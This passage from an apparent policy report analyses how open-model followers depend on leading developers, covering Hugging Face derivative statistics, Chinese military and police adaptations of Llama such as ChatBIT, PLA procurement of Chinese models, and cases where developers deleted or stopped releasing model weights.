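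Relabelling a copy with a different licence makes it harder for a leading developer to bar users through its own licence. Changing the label does not give the uploader the right to change the terms, but a newcomer who downloads an "Apache" model two generations removed from the original may not know that Google's or Meta's conditions still apply.

Descriptions also get shorter, with a parent model's about twice as long as its child's on average. The list of languages shrinks too, usually towards English alone. Far more followers narrow a multilingual model than extend one to a new language.

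These are changes in labels, which are only uploaders' descriptions of what their models can do. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) comes closer to measuring abilities by studying a trait that is hard to add, the capacity to take in images as well as text. Among 22,928 fine-tunes of text-only models in Laufer and colleagues' data, he found only 50 (0.218%) with an image task. Of the fine-tunes that handled images, 94.5% had a parent that already could.

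Fine-tuning thus almost never let a model handle a new type of input, such as images, and followers had to wait for a larger developer to release a model that could. They waited about a month for Google's Gemma family and about 26 months for Zhipu's GLM. Missing tags weaken this result somewhat, because about 60% of the image models had no recorded parent. Cebrian notes that many image models contain an existing text model, so some followers may have built image models from text models without recording it.

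### Many small adaptations, few of them used

Wei and colleagues' breakdown shows how modest most derivatives are.

| Type | Number | Share of the four types |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 | 41% |
| Fine-tune | 243,502 | 37% |
| Quantized copy | 124,908 | 19% |
| Merge | 14,455 | 2% |

Six in ten of the derivative models counted are adapters or quantized copies, which leave the base model's learned abilities largely unchanged. The fine-tune tag covers everything from an afternoon's work to months of training. Hugging Face also has no separate tag for continued pretraining, the most expensive kind of derivative for a follower to make.

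Most of these models have few users. According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face's August report found that 85.6% of all public models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Hugging Face's March report gives the top 200 models 49.6% of all downloads, but this looks like a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for a larger group of 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week.

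Followers also rarely build on one another. Fewer than 5% of the derivatives that Wei and colleagues recorded have derivatives of their own. For those 29,286 models, they calculated an index of whether later developers switched to the new model or kept going back to its parent:

index = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

In the 90 days after a model's release, X is the number of new models built on it but not on its parent, Y is the number built on both, and Z is the number built on the parent but not on the released model. With X = 3, Y = 1 and Z = 2, the index is 1/6, a slight move towards the released model. If everyone stays with the parent, the index is −1.

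The average score was −0.53. Adapters scored lowest and fine-tunes highest, though most fine-tunes still scored below zero. Wei and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the community mostly reinforces existing lines of development. However, the index tends to give low scores to models derived from popular ones, whatever their quality. A fine-tune with 20 derivatives would score −0.92 if its parent gained 500 others in the same period. Scores typically turned positive only for models with about 150 derivatives or more.

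Followers keep returning to the leader's original model, so if the leader stopped releasing weights, none of the existing derivatives would be an obvious successor. Followers could go on using the old base, as many still do with Llama, but interest in any one model lasts only about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's March report.

### Dependence without the frontier

The large number of Qwen derivatives does not measure how close any of them is to the best models. The open models that come closest are mostly original releases from other companies. 凤凰网 reports that leading open models match the scores of top closed models on some benchmarks two to five months later. It also reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Yet neither company's models accounted for more than about 1% of new derivatives in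 February. Most followers on Hugging Face choose a base that fits on their computers, and a model with a trillion weights is too large.

According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face's August report found that most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were based on Chinese ones. The main exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, Arcee AI's Trinity-Large and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which has 952 billion weights. But that count includes models that were only quantized, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips, as well as fine-tuned ones. The chipmaker AMD uploaded many converted copies of very large models and no original of that size. If Chinese releases stopped, AMD would have fewer models to convert, a much smaller loss than Cursor or Harvey would face.

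These counts are a poor measure of models like Cursor's and Harvey's. Cursor has kept Composer 2's weights private, so the model isn't included in Kimi's total on Hugging Face, even though it took three times as much computing power as its base. An adapter trained in an afternoon counts toward the total if it is uploaded with the right tag.

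## What papers on military use of Llama in China report

Military researchers seldom have a reason to upload their models to Hugging Face, so its counts are almost no help in measuring military use. Most of what outsiders know about Chinese military use of Llama comes from a handful of articles in Chinese journals, which analysts and reporters abroad publicised in late 2024. Each article shows that a particular group tried something and thought the result worth publishing, but readers can rarely tell from it how common the practice was or whether the system worked outside the group's own test.

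### ChatBIT

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) presented the case that drew the most attention, a model called ChatBIT, in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*. The paper appeared in June 2024 in a journal of the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, presumably the source of the "BIT" in the name, and one at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research body. The paper lists one grant, from Beijing's municipal science foundation.

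The authors wanted a model for open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of public material such as news, websites and journals. They found that general language models made up too much to use directly for this, so they gathered about 100,000 dialogue records from the internet and fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight Llama on them. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), a survey for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, cites the article when explaining low-rank adaptation, so the authors probably used that method.

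In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, the Reuters reporters Pomfret and Pang could not confirm how much computing power ChatBIT took, but it can't have been much. Stanford's Alpaca took 24 GPU-hours to train on 52,000 short examples. ChatBIT used about twice as many examples and a base model about twice the size, so it would have taken about four times as long, or roughly 100 GPU-hours. If the dialogues were long, it could have taken several hundred. ChatBIT therefore depended on its base model about as heavily as Alpaca did.

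Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chat model that the academic group LMSYS had also fine-tuned from Llama. They used four scores that all measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer.

| Score | What it counts, in its usual form | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | The answer's word sequences, up to four words long, that also occur in the reference | 2.39 |
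| ROUGE-1 | The reference's single words that occur in the answer | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | The reference's pairs of neighbouring words that occur in the answer | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed | 1.59 |

If the reference answer is "The laboratory is based in Maryland", the wrong answer "The laboratory is based in Nevada" scores 83 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 because it repeats five of the six words. "Its headquarters are at Adelphi, Maryland" is right and more precise, but it scores 17 because it repeats only one word. Over many questions, scores do tend to rise as answers improve, but they also rise when a model picks up the reference's phrasing.

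ChatBIT's leads are small. If the scores run from 0 to 100, as is usual, it matched about three more words in every hundred of the reference than Vicuna did. Training on 100,000 similar dialogues would teach a model the usual length, tone and vocabulary of such answers, which alone could produce a lead of this size. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but the scores only weakly support that. The project began with a complaint about invented facts, which a count of shared words barely measures.

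Cheung relays two examples from the article. ChatBIT accurately described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory when asked about it, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave the fuller explanation of a concept used in evaluating weapons. The researchers picked these examples, so the examples probably show ChatBIT at its best.

Vicuna was also an easy model to beat. By September 2023 Alibaba and Baichuan had published their own models, which were better suited to Chinese. The ChatBIT team may have started too early to use them. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) notes that Chinese academic and military journals usually publish one to two years after the work is done.

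Joelle Pineau, a vice president for AI research at Meta, told Reuters that the 100,000 records used to fine-tune ChatBIT were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Those trillions are pretraining data, and ChatBIT was built on a model Meta had already pretrained. But 100,000 records is also small for fine-tuning, since the Chinese Alpaca project used two to four million instructions and answers. Pineau's doubt about what the team had achieved therefore seems fair.

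Cheung writes that the military authors presented ChatBIT's results as evidence that it was ready for deployment. The passage Pomfret and Pang quote is more tentative, describing strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses the team will explore "in the future, through technological refinement". Pomfret and Pang found no statement in the article on whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

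### Two mistakes in the coverage

Reuters reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when those models came out. Cheung's survey shows that the 90% figure described Vicuna, not ChatBIT, which beat Vicuna by two or three points. The figure had probably already been garbled, since LMSYS's March 2023 announcement put Vicuna at 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, with GPT-4 as the judge. Neither version of the claim covers military questions, and a small lead over Vicuna on wording does not show that ChatBIT is more than 90% as capable as GPT-4 or ChatGPT.

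Some accounts also misidentify the base model. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 13B and date its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, also names Llama 2 as the base. Cheung describes the base as a version of Llama 2 but cites Meta's February 2023 paper for it and says it was trained on one trillion tokens, whereas Llama 2 was trained on two trillion.

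Zhang and colleagues call their base model "LLaMA-13B" in their abstract, the capitalization Meta used for the first Llama and dropped for the second. They could have used the old spelling loosely, but the first Llama fits the evidence much better. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, also calls it Llama 13B, without a version number.

If ChatBIT was built on the first Llama, its base model was sixteen months old when the article appeared, and the team didn't need Llama 2 or Llama 3, which Meta had released since. In that case, ChatBIT could have come out the same even if Meta had stopped publishing weights in the spring of 2023.

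### Other military and police papers

Cheung's survey covers several more projects that used Llama. The firmest quantitative result comes from researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, who simulated an aircraft defending itself with electronic jamming. Llama 2 chose the overall strategy, and a separate program trained by reinforcement learning made the moment-to-moment adjustments. The combined system received about 25 to 31% more reward.

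The reward is the number of points that the researchers' own program gives for each action, so a 25% rise means 25% more points in that simulation. The effect on a real aircraft would depend on how accurate the simulation is and how the researchers chose to award points. Another language model of similar quality could presumably have replaced Llama, because the system used Llama to choose settings for the other program.

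Researchers at an institute of Norinco, a large state-owned arms maker, proposed using models such as Llama 2 to control computer-generated forces, the simulated units that troops train against. Cheung describes how the approach could improve training but reports no measured results.

The policing papers discuss more mundane uses. Llama-based models would summarise incident reports, sort events by type and draw on sources such as crime records and social media posts, so that officers could spend more time on emergencies. According to Cheung, police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, were studying these methods. The policing papers matter for a different reason from the military ones, which is that police systems process information about ordinary residents and a modest model may be good enough for that.

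Cheung concludes that such adaptations "are improving the country's national defense capabilities". The papers support a narrower claim that Cheung made to Reuters, that PLA experts had been systematically studying open models and trying to use them. The survey also states that researchers build training sets from classified documents and live operational data, but the footnote cites an article on smart policing in a security magazine. ChatBIT's training dialogues came from the internet.

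### Meta's licence

Meta's terms prohibited using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use was unauthorised and broke the company's acceptable use policy. Reuters reported that Meta had few ways to enforce these terms because its models were public, and Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers".

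To enforce a licence, its owner has to find out who is breaking it and have some means of stopping them. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its developers chose to publish. By then the model was finished, and the Llama model it was built on was stored on computers that Meta could not reach. Meta would have needed a court that could compel a Chinese military academy to comply, and it is hard to think of one. William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar".

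In November 2024, the month of the Reuters story, Meta opened Llama to US government agencies and defence contractors for cybersecurity and intelligence work. RSIS criticises this as an example of a company setting its stated principles aside. The ban on military use had worked best against these American contractors, which have lawyers and government clients and presumably avoided Llama until Meta gave permission. The ChatBIT team had used it without permission.

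### Chinese models in the same institutes

PLA researchers were already considering Chinese models as bases in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 made them famous. Haver collected patent applications that PLA bodies and arms makers filed late that year. In December, within six months of the ChatBIT article, its co-author Geng Guotong and colleagues at the same institute applied for a patent on fine-tuning a model to write Chinese news briefs from English websites. The application lists Llama as one of several possible base models, along with BLOOM, an open model from the international BigScience project, and three Chinese families: ChatGLM from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, Alibaba's Qwen, and Baichuan.

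Norinco researchers presented their Llama 2 proposal in August 2024. In October, a Norinco academy applied for a patent on an intelligence model built from ChatGLM, which it proposed to train on many kinds of intelligence, from public sources to intercepted signals. Other PLA researchers kept using Meta's models. An October patent application from the National University of Defense Technology, on processing satellite images, repeatedly refers to the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Code Llama.

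Naming a model in a patent application is weak evidence that the applicant used it. Applicants often list many possible components so that the patent covers all of them. One application from September 2024 names Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, three Google DeepMind models whose weights the company never released.

*An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, from the newsletter China: Technosphere, describes a domestic military model that launched in 2023, runs on specialised Huawei hardware and already has users in PLA units. If this is accurate, the PLA already had an alternative that did not depend on Meta's continued goodwill when the ChatBIT article appeared.

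### What the PLA has tried to buy

From 2025 onward, the best evidence comes from procurement notices, which are more current than journal articles. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), written for CSET, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. These notices record what a buyer wants, but they do not establish that anyone delivered it or that it worked.

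Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek models. The platform they searched publishes about 25,000 notices a day, or around 4.5 million in six months, so the DeepSeek documents were roughly one in a hundred thousand. Most of the other notices presumably have nothing to do with software, and secret purchases would not appear on the platform. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts.

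For an October 2025 report, Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. It saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, even though Qwen was by then the most popular base model on Hugging Face. Reuters, like Cheung and Lau, points to politics, particularly "algorithmic sovereignty", Beijing's aim of depending less on Western technology. PLA researchers also credit DeepSeek's models with running on less advanced Huawei chips. Neither reason explains why the PLA would pass over Qwen, which is also Chinese. DeepSeek's fame in early 2025 may be enough to explain the preference.

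IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The committees traced PLA interest in commercial models back to October 2024, when a notice called for Zhipu's GLM on a military office network. In January 2026 the military wanted servers that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek for a command information system. In May it asked for comments on a project that would require DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax models to work on a network with no internet connection. In July, one notice asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records, and another asked for DeepSeek at a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems.

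If one of the four Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, the project in the May notice would suffer little harm. The buyer asks for four model families on a closed network, so it would have the local copies and alternatives that a follower needs when a developer withdraws.

Annex A of the House report raises a separate concern about Zhipu. It describes several visits to the company's Beijing headquarters, the latest in August 2026, by people associated with a PLA bureau that the committees link to signals intelligence and cyber espionage. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the company and the bureau, but they do not report what the visitors discussed. According to the table of contents that the House Homeland Security Committee published, the annex is at most a page long, and there is also a classified annex. The visits are a reason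 to worry about Zhipu, but they are little evidence of which models the PLA runs.

### Prototypes and working systems

Most of the published cases stop well short of a system that soldiers use every day.

| Case | Date | Base | Stage that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | June 2024 | Llama | Tested on questions and answers |
| Norinco's simulated forces | August 2024 | Llama 2 | Proposal |
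| Aircraft maker's jamming study | October 2024 | Llama 2 | Tested in simulation |
| Norinco intelligence model | October 2024 | ChatGLM | Patent, granted May 2025 |
| Norinco P60 vehicle | February 2025 | DeepSeek | Shown to the public |
| Contractor's intelligence model | By mid-2025 | DeepSeek | Supplied to the PLA, according to the contractor |
| Cyber range | July 2026 | DeepSeek | Purchase notice for a training facility |

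In February 2025, Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Officials promoted it as an early showcase for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released R1 only weeks earlier, which is too little time to design a vehicle around a language model, so DeepSeek was more likely a late addition to an existing machine. Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all the products in the documents it reviewed.

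The contractor's claim may be the most important entry because it describes a delivery. Haver infers from it that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but warns that suppliers have an incentive to exaggerate. Cheung and Lau describe more routine uses. A senior engineer at an aircraft design institute in Shenyang said that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. Police forces were mostly running pilots and used the model for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

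The performance claims are even more doubtful. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the matching numbers look more like a slogan than a measurement. Cheung and Lau also cite specialists at a PLA artillery and air defence academy who considered R1 too large for small vehicles and aircraft, and preferred the "more compact" V3. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, and the two are the same size, so either the specialists or the people summarising them had mixed up the models.

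Cheung and Lau report that some PLA analysts are openly sceptical, complaining about unstable or over-aggressive tactical suggestions, delays that vary from run to run, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

### Did Chinese models replace Llama?

The shift in press coverage from Llama in 2024 to DeepSeek in 2025 does not establish that the PLA switched models, because the Llama evidence comes mainly from articles and patents and the DeepSeek evidence mainly from tenders. Researchers can download Llama without buying anything, so a project like ChatBIT may never produce a tender. Officials writing tenders have good reason to ask for a Chinese product while Beijing is pressing buyers to choose domestic technology. Laboratories could therefore still be using Llama even if tenders do not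 mention it. Because of publication lag, articles about work done in 2025 may only now be appearing.

Better evidence of a shift from Llama to Chinese models would be a yearly count of the models named in the same kind of document, or a team that rebuilt the same tool on a new base model. The closest example is Geng's patent application, which still lists Llama, alongside Chinese models. It seems safe to say that Chinese models became the normal choice for PLA purchases by 2025, but it is less certain that they displaced Llama in research.

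To the extent that PLA researchers switched from Llama to Chinese models, they did so because the Chinese models had improved, because of the hardware that the state wanted its armed forces to buy, and because of politics. An American withdrawal didn't cause the switch, since Meta was still releasing Llama models in the autumn of 2024, when PLA institutes were already naming Chinese alternatives in their patents. A ban on Llama would have affected these researchers more in 2023, when they had fewer good alternatives, than in 2026, when the PLA's own buyers no longer ask for it. Even in 2023, though, Cui and colleagues and others were sharing adapted copies.

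PLA researchers still draw on American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in July 2026 and found that distillation was widespread, including from closed American models. Researchers from PLA Unit 96941 had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on those summaries so that it could run inside military networks. What appears to be the same study, which Cheung also cites, found no significant difference in accuracy between the two models' summaries. OpenAI has never released GPT-3.5's weights. The unit needed open weights only for the Chinese model it trained, and Chinese developers could supply those.

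## What happened when developers deleted models or stopped releasing them

Developers have deleted published weights, barred some users by licence, and stopped releasing new models. Each case is a natural experiment, since it changed followers' circumstances without a researcher arranging it. The effects are hard to isolate in every case because rivals usually released a comparable model around the same time. The deletions barely slowed followers. Meta's long pause after Llama 4 matters more but is much harder to interpret.

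### The first Llama's leak

When Meta first released Llama on 24 February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan a week later. BitTorrent users send pieces of a file to one another instead of downloading it from a central server, so a copyright owner has no single host to complain to.

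Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, which do respond to complaints, and Meta filed takedown requests. In a notice dated 20 March 2023, Meta (2023) accused GitHub of hosting the material or helping people download it. The repository it named belonged to a network of 403 linked copies. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network because it contained more than 100 repositories and Meta alleged that most or all of them infringed to the same extent.

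That did not affect the torrent or the files already on people's computers. In June 2023 two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, complained to Meta that the model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) summarises their letter, which was mainly about weak vetting, so it is poor evidence of how easy the file was to find by then.

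The licence did affect how followers shared their work. When LMSYS announced its Vicuna model at the end of March 2023, it published only the difference between Vicuna's weights and Llama's:

D = W_Vicuna − W_Llama

LMSYS released Vicuna as the difference between its weights and Llama's, which users who already had Llama could add to their copy to recover Vicuna. The difference is as large as the model and useless alone, so this method kept LMSYS from distributing Meta's weights. The restriction mostly inconvenienced people who obeyed it, because a researcher without Llama had to apply to Meta and wait, while someone who had torrented the leaked weights could start at once.

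Meta ended the episode in July 2023, four months after the GitHub notice, by releasing Llama 2 under terms that allowed most commercial use. Takedown notices had failed to recover the leaked file in those months, but the episode was too short to show whether years of enforcement would have discouraged companies from building on it.

### WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

On 15 April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. In an apology the next day, reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had missed a required toxicity test, which checks how readily a model produces abusive text. It said it was unfamiliar with the company's new release process and was completing the test quickly.

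Several people who had downloaded WizardLM-2 before Microsoft withdrew it re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, 404 Media reports. Microsoft had released the model under the irrevocable Apache 2.0 licence, so they were allowed to do this. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had started hosting WizardLM-2 just before the withdrawal. It kept the model available as an experimental model named "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", ran its own toxicity test and published the results.

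The official version of WizardLM-2 apparently remained unavailable for a long time. A snapshot of the WizardLM team's Hugging Face page, which seems to date from the end of 2024, lists ten models, none updated after 19 January. Anyone who wanted WizardLM-2 that year would have used a copy uploaded by someone else.

Few followers needed to build on WizardLM-2, a fine-tune of Mixtral-8x22B. Mistral left Mixtral-8x22B online and released its own instruction-tuned version two days after Microsoft launched WizardLM-2. Meta released Llama 3 the next day. In Lambert and Brand's list of the most downloaded models with between 100 billion and 250 billion weights as of May 2026, Mistral's instruction-tuned version is second with 6.1 million downloads, and WizardLM-2 is not in the top ten. WizardLM-2 was probably used more than the list implies, because re-uploads scattered across many accounts would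 be hard to count, but it never became a standard base.

Runway, an American company that makes video-generation software, withdrew a much more widely used model, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it had published in October 2022. In late August 2024 it removed its models from Hugging Face without giving a public reason, and programs that fetched Stable Diffusion 1.5 by its Hugging Face name began to fail. Other users uploaded copies. The maintainers of Diffusers, the standard library for running image generators, changed their documentation to point to a copy under an account named after the model. Most developers could fix their programs by changing a name in their code.

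Removing Stable Diffusion 1.5 could have done more harm than removing WizardLM-2 because so much depended on it. Hobbyists and companies had made thousands of low-rank adaptations for it, which newcomers could not have used if every copy of the base model had disappeared. But the licence allowed redistribution, so the mirrors were legal, and they were easy to find. Users didn't have to switch to newer models, although good ones existed, such as FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs had released at the start of the same month.

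Deleting a model makes it harder for followers to trust the remaining copies, because someone could alter the weights before re-uploading them. A follower can check a copy by comparing its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes) with the original's, but only if someone recorded the original hash.

These cases also overstate how well deleted models survive, because people mostly notice deletions of popular models. Most public models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. If a developer deletes one of these, there may be no copy to re-upload, and the deletion is unlikely to be reported.

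### European users and Llama's image models

Meta has also barred users by location. Its terms for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, did not license the two models that accept images to individuals living in the European Union or companies based there. Meta had blamed the exclusion on an unpredictable regulatory environment. People in the EU could still use products that others had built on those models. The exclusion covered all of Llama 4, because every model in that family accepts images, so a company based in the EU could lawfully fine-tune the text-only Llama 3.3 but not its successor.

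The effect on European followers is unmeasured, and the usual statistics can't be used to measure it. Lambert and Brand assign each download to the region where the model's developer has its headquarters, so their European figures count downloads of models from companies like Mistral, wherever the downloaders live.

The exclusion applied to image models but not text models, so a crude check is to compare Meta with Alibaba on each.

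| Kind of model | Meta | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 152.4 million downloads | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, 133.8 million |
| Text and images | Llama 3.2 11B Vision Instruct, 17.9 million | Qwen2.5-VL 7B Instruct, 64.6 million |

Meta was slightly ahead in text and far behind in images. The exclusion could have contributed, since it would put off European developers and companies elsewhere that wanted to distribute their work in Europe. But the image models also differ in size and quality, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL several months after Llama 3.2, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

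European developers still had lawful substitutes. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Mistral's Pixtral, which both accept images, came out in the month before Llama 3.2, with versions under Apache 2.0. The exclusion may have pushed some Europeans towards Chinese models, but it left few of them without a model to build on.

### What Meta stopped releasing

Meta's pause is the most important case because Meta was the main supplier. It stopped publishing new flagship language models but left the old Llama weights online and continued to let people use them.

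Meta gave the first public hint of a change in July 2025, three months after Llama 4. In the open letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of the risks of more advanced systems. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) read this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases.

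| Date | Meta's release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Public |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | Public, Apache 2.0 |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | Public, Meta's own licence |
| Autumn 2026 | Muse Wonder, more advanced than Muse Spark Open | Closed |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced that the model would run Meta's own products and selected partners would get a private preview through an online interface. Fortune (2026) judged this more restrictive than the paid services of Meta's rivals. Meta said at the time that it hoped to release later versions openly. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg announced in August that Meta would resume releasing some open models, now that its new AI division was up and running.

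The gap between public flagships, from Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open, was about eighteen months. For most of that time Meta had no finished replacement to withhold. Meta said in its launch post for Muse Spark that it had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems from the ground up. It had also previewed Behemoth, a Llama 4 model with nearly two trillion weights, in April 2025, but did not release it. For only about six months, from April to October 2026, Meta held back a flagship that it was already using in products. Followers had no new Llama throughout the eighteen months, but only that last period resembles a deliberate decision to withdraw.

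Meta has only partly returned to releasing open weights. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use the model free, which implies that some cannot. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta intends to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, which leaves followers with Meta's second-best model.

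### Followers left Llama before Meta stopped

The steepest fall in Llama's use appears in data from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to hosted models. Lambert and Brand calculated that Meta's share of the tokens open models processed there peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and was zero by August.

OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most used open models each month, so a developer scores zero if all its models rank below tenth. Llama's zero means that it had dropped out of the top ten, but people were certainly still running it.

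Meta's share of tokens also began to fall while the company was still releasing weights, so a withdrawal can't explain the start of the decline. The share peaked in the month when DeepSeek released R1, three months before Llama 4 came out and six months before Zuckerberg's letter. Users were leaving Llama for a stronger model, and by June 2025 DeepSeek had up to 75.6% of the tokens. Lambert and Brand place Meta's collapse after Llama 4, which suggests that users found the new model disappointing.

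DeepSeek's share on OpenRouter fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, even though it kept releasing models. That drop of 44.5 points was larger than Meta's 37.4. Over the same winter, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi went from zero to 27.2% within weeks of releasing MiMo-V2-Flash in December. Shares on OpenRouter are so volatile that a developer can lose most of its share while still releasing models. Prices and free trials can affect shares, as can model quality.

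Switching models is also unusually easy on OpenRouter. A customer changes the model's name in a request and may have to adjust some prompts. A follower that has fine-tuned Llama has to repeat that training on the new base model, and one that has continued pretraining has to repeat much more. OpenRouter's data therefore indicate how fast the least committed users can switch, which is probably faster than most followers can.

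The derivative counts show the same order of events. Qwen's lasting rise began with Qwen2.5 in September 2024, seven months before Llama 4. Llama's share of new derivatives had already fallen to about 10% by May 2025, and it stayed near that level through March 2026. If the end of releases had driven followers away, the share should have kept falling during the pause.

Most of the move to Qwen came in late 2024, before Meta's pause, when Llama 3 was doing well and Meta was still advertising its commitment to openness. Qwen offered good models in many sizes under a permissive licence, which explains the move better than the idea that followers anticipated the pause, though some may have guessed from Llama 4's reception that Meta's open programme was in trouble. The pause probably confirmed a change that was already under way, and it may have stopped Meta from reversing it.

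Download counts from Lambert and Brand are another reason to doubt that the pause hurt existing users much. Llama's cumulative downloads grew by about 152 million, from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, with no new flagship. Rai reported that Hugging Face had recorded 227 million downloads of Meta's models in 2026. That report was published four days after Muse Glimmer appeared, so nearly all of those downloads were of older models. Automated tests account for some of the downloads, but followers were plainly still using the models Meta had left online.

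### American models after Llama

Followers who could use Chinese models had plenty of choice during Meta's pause. Some could not or preferred not to, as might be the case for a defence contractor that had adopted Llama after Meta opened it to US agencies in November 2024. The pause's effect on them depended on how soon a comparable American model arrived.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, four months after Llama 4, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. Google had released Gemma 3 in March, so small American models were available throughout. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* placed the larger gpt-oss slightly behind the best Chinese open model of the time, MiniMax M2, on a combined index of benchmarks. By May 2026 the larger gpt-oss had 37.8 million downloads, while the next most popular model of similar size, Mistral's instruction-tuned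 Mixtral-8x22B, had 6.1 million.

Nvidia's Nemotron models, the Allen Institute's Olmo and IBM's Granite grew more slowly. The table compares downloads over roughly the same months.

| Developer | Downloads | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama, all older models) | about 152 million | September 2025 to March 2026 |
| OpenAI | 79.0 million | July 2025 to March 2026 |
| Nvidia | 30.7 million | August 2025 to March 2026 |
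| Allen Institute for AI | 14.8 million | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| IBM | 8.6 million | August 2025 to March 2026 |

The four newer suppliers together had about 133 million, less than the old Llama models gained in a somewhat shorter time. Interconnects, which uses the same data as Lambert and Brand, concluded that the West "isn't close to replacing Llama". That is right about popularity, but gpt-oss was enough for a follower that needed one good American base, and the wait for it was short.

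Followers that needed a very large model waited longer. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two anonymous answers, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024 and was still ahead in January 2026. The gap appeared while Meta was still releasing flagship models, so Meta's pause didn't cause it, but a successful Llama 4 might have closed it. American companies that wanted the strongest open base model, such as Cursor, used Chinese ones.

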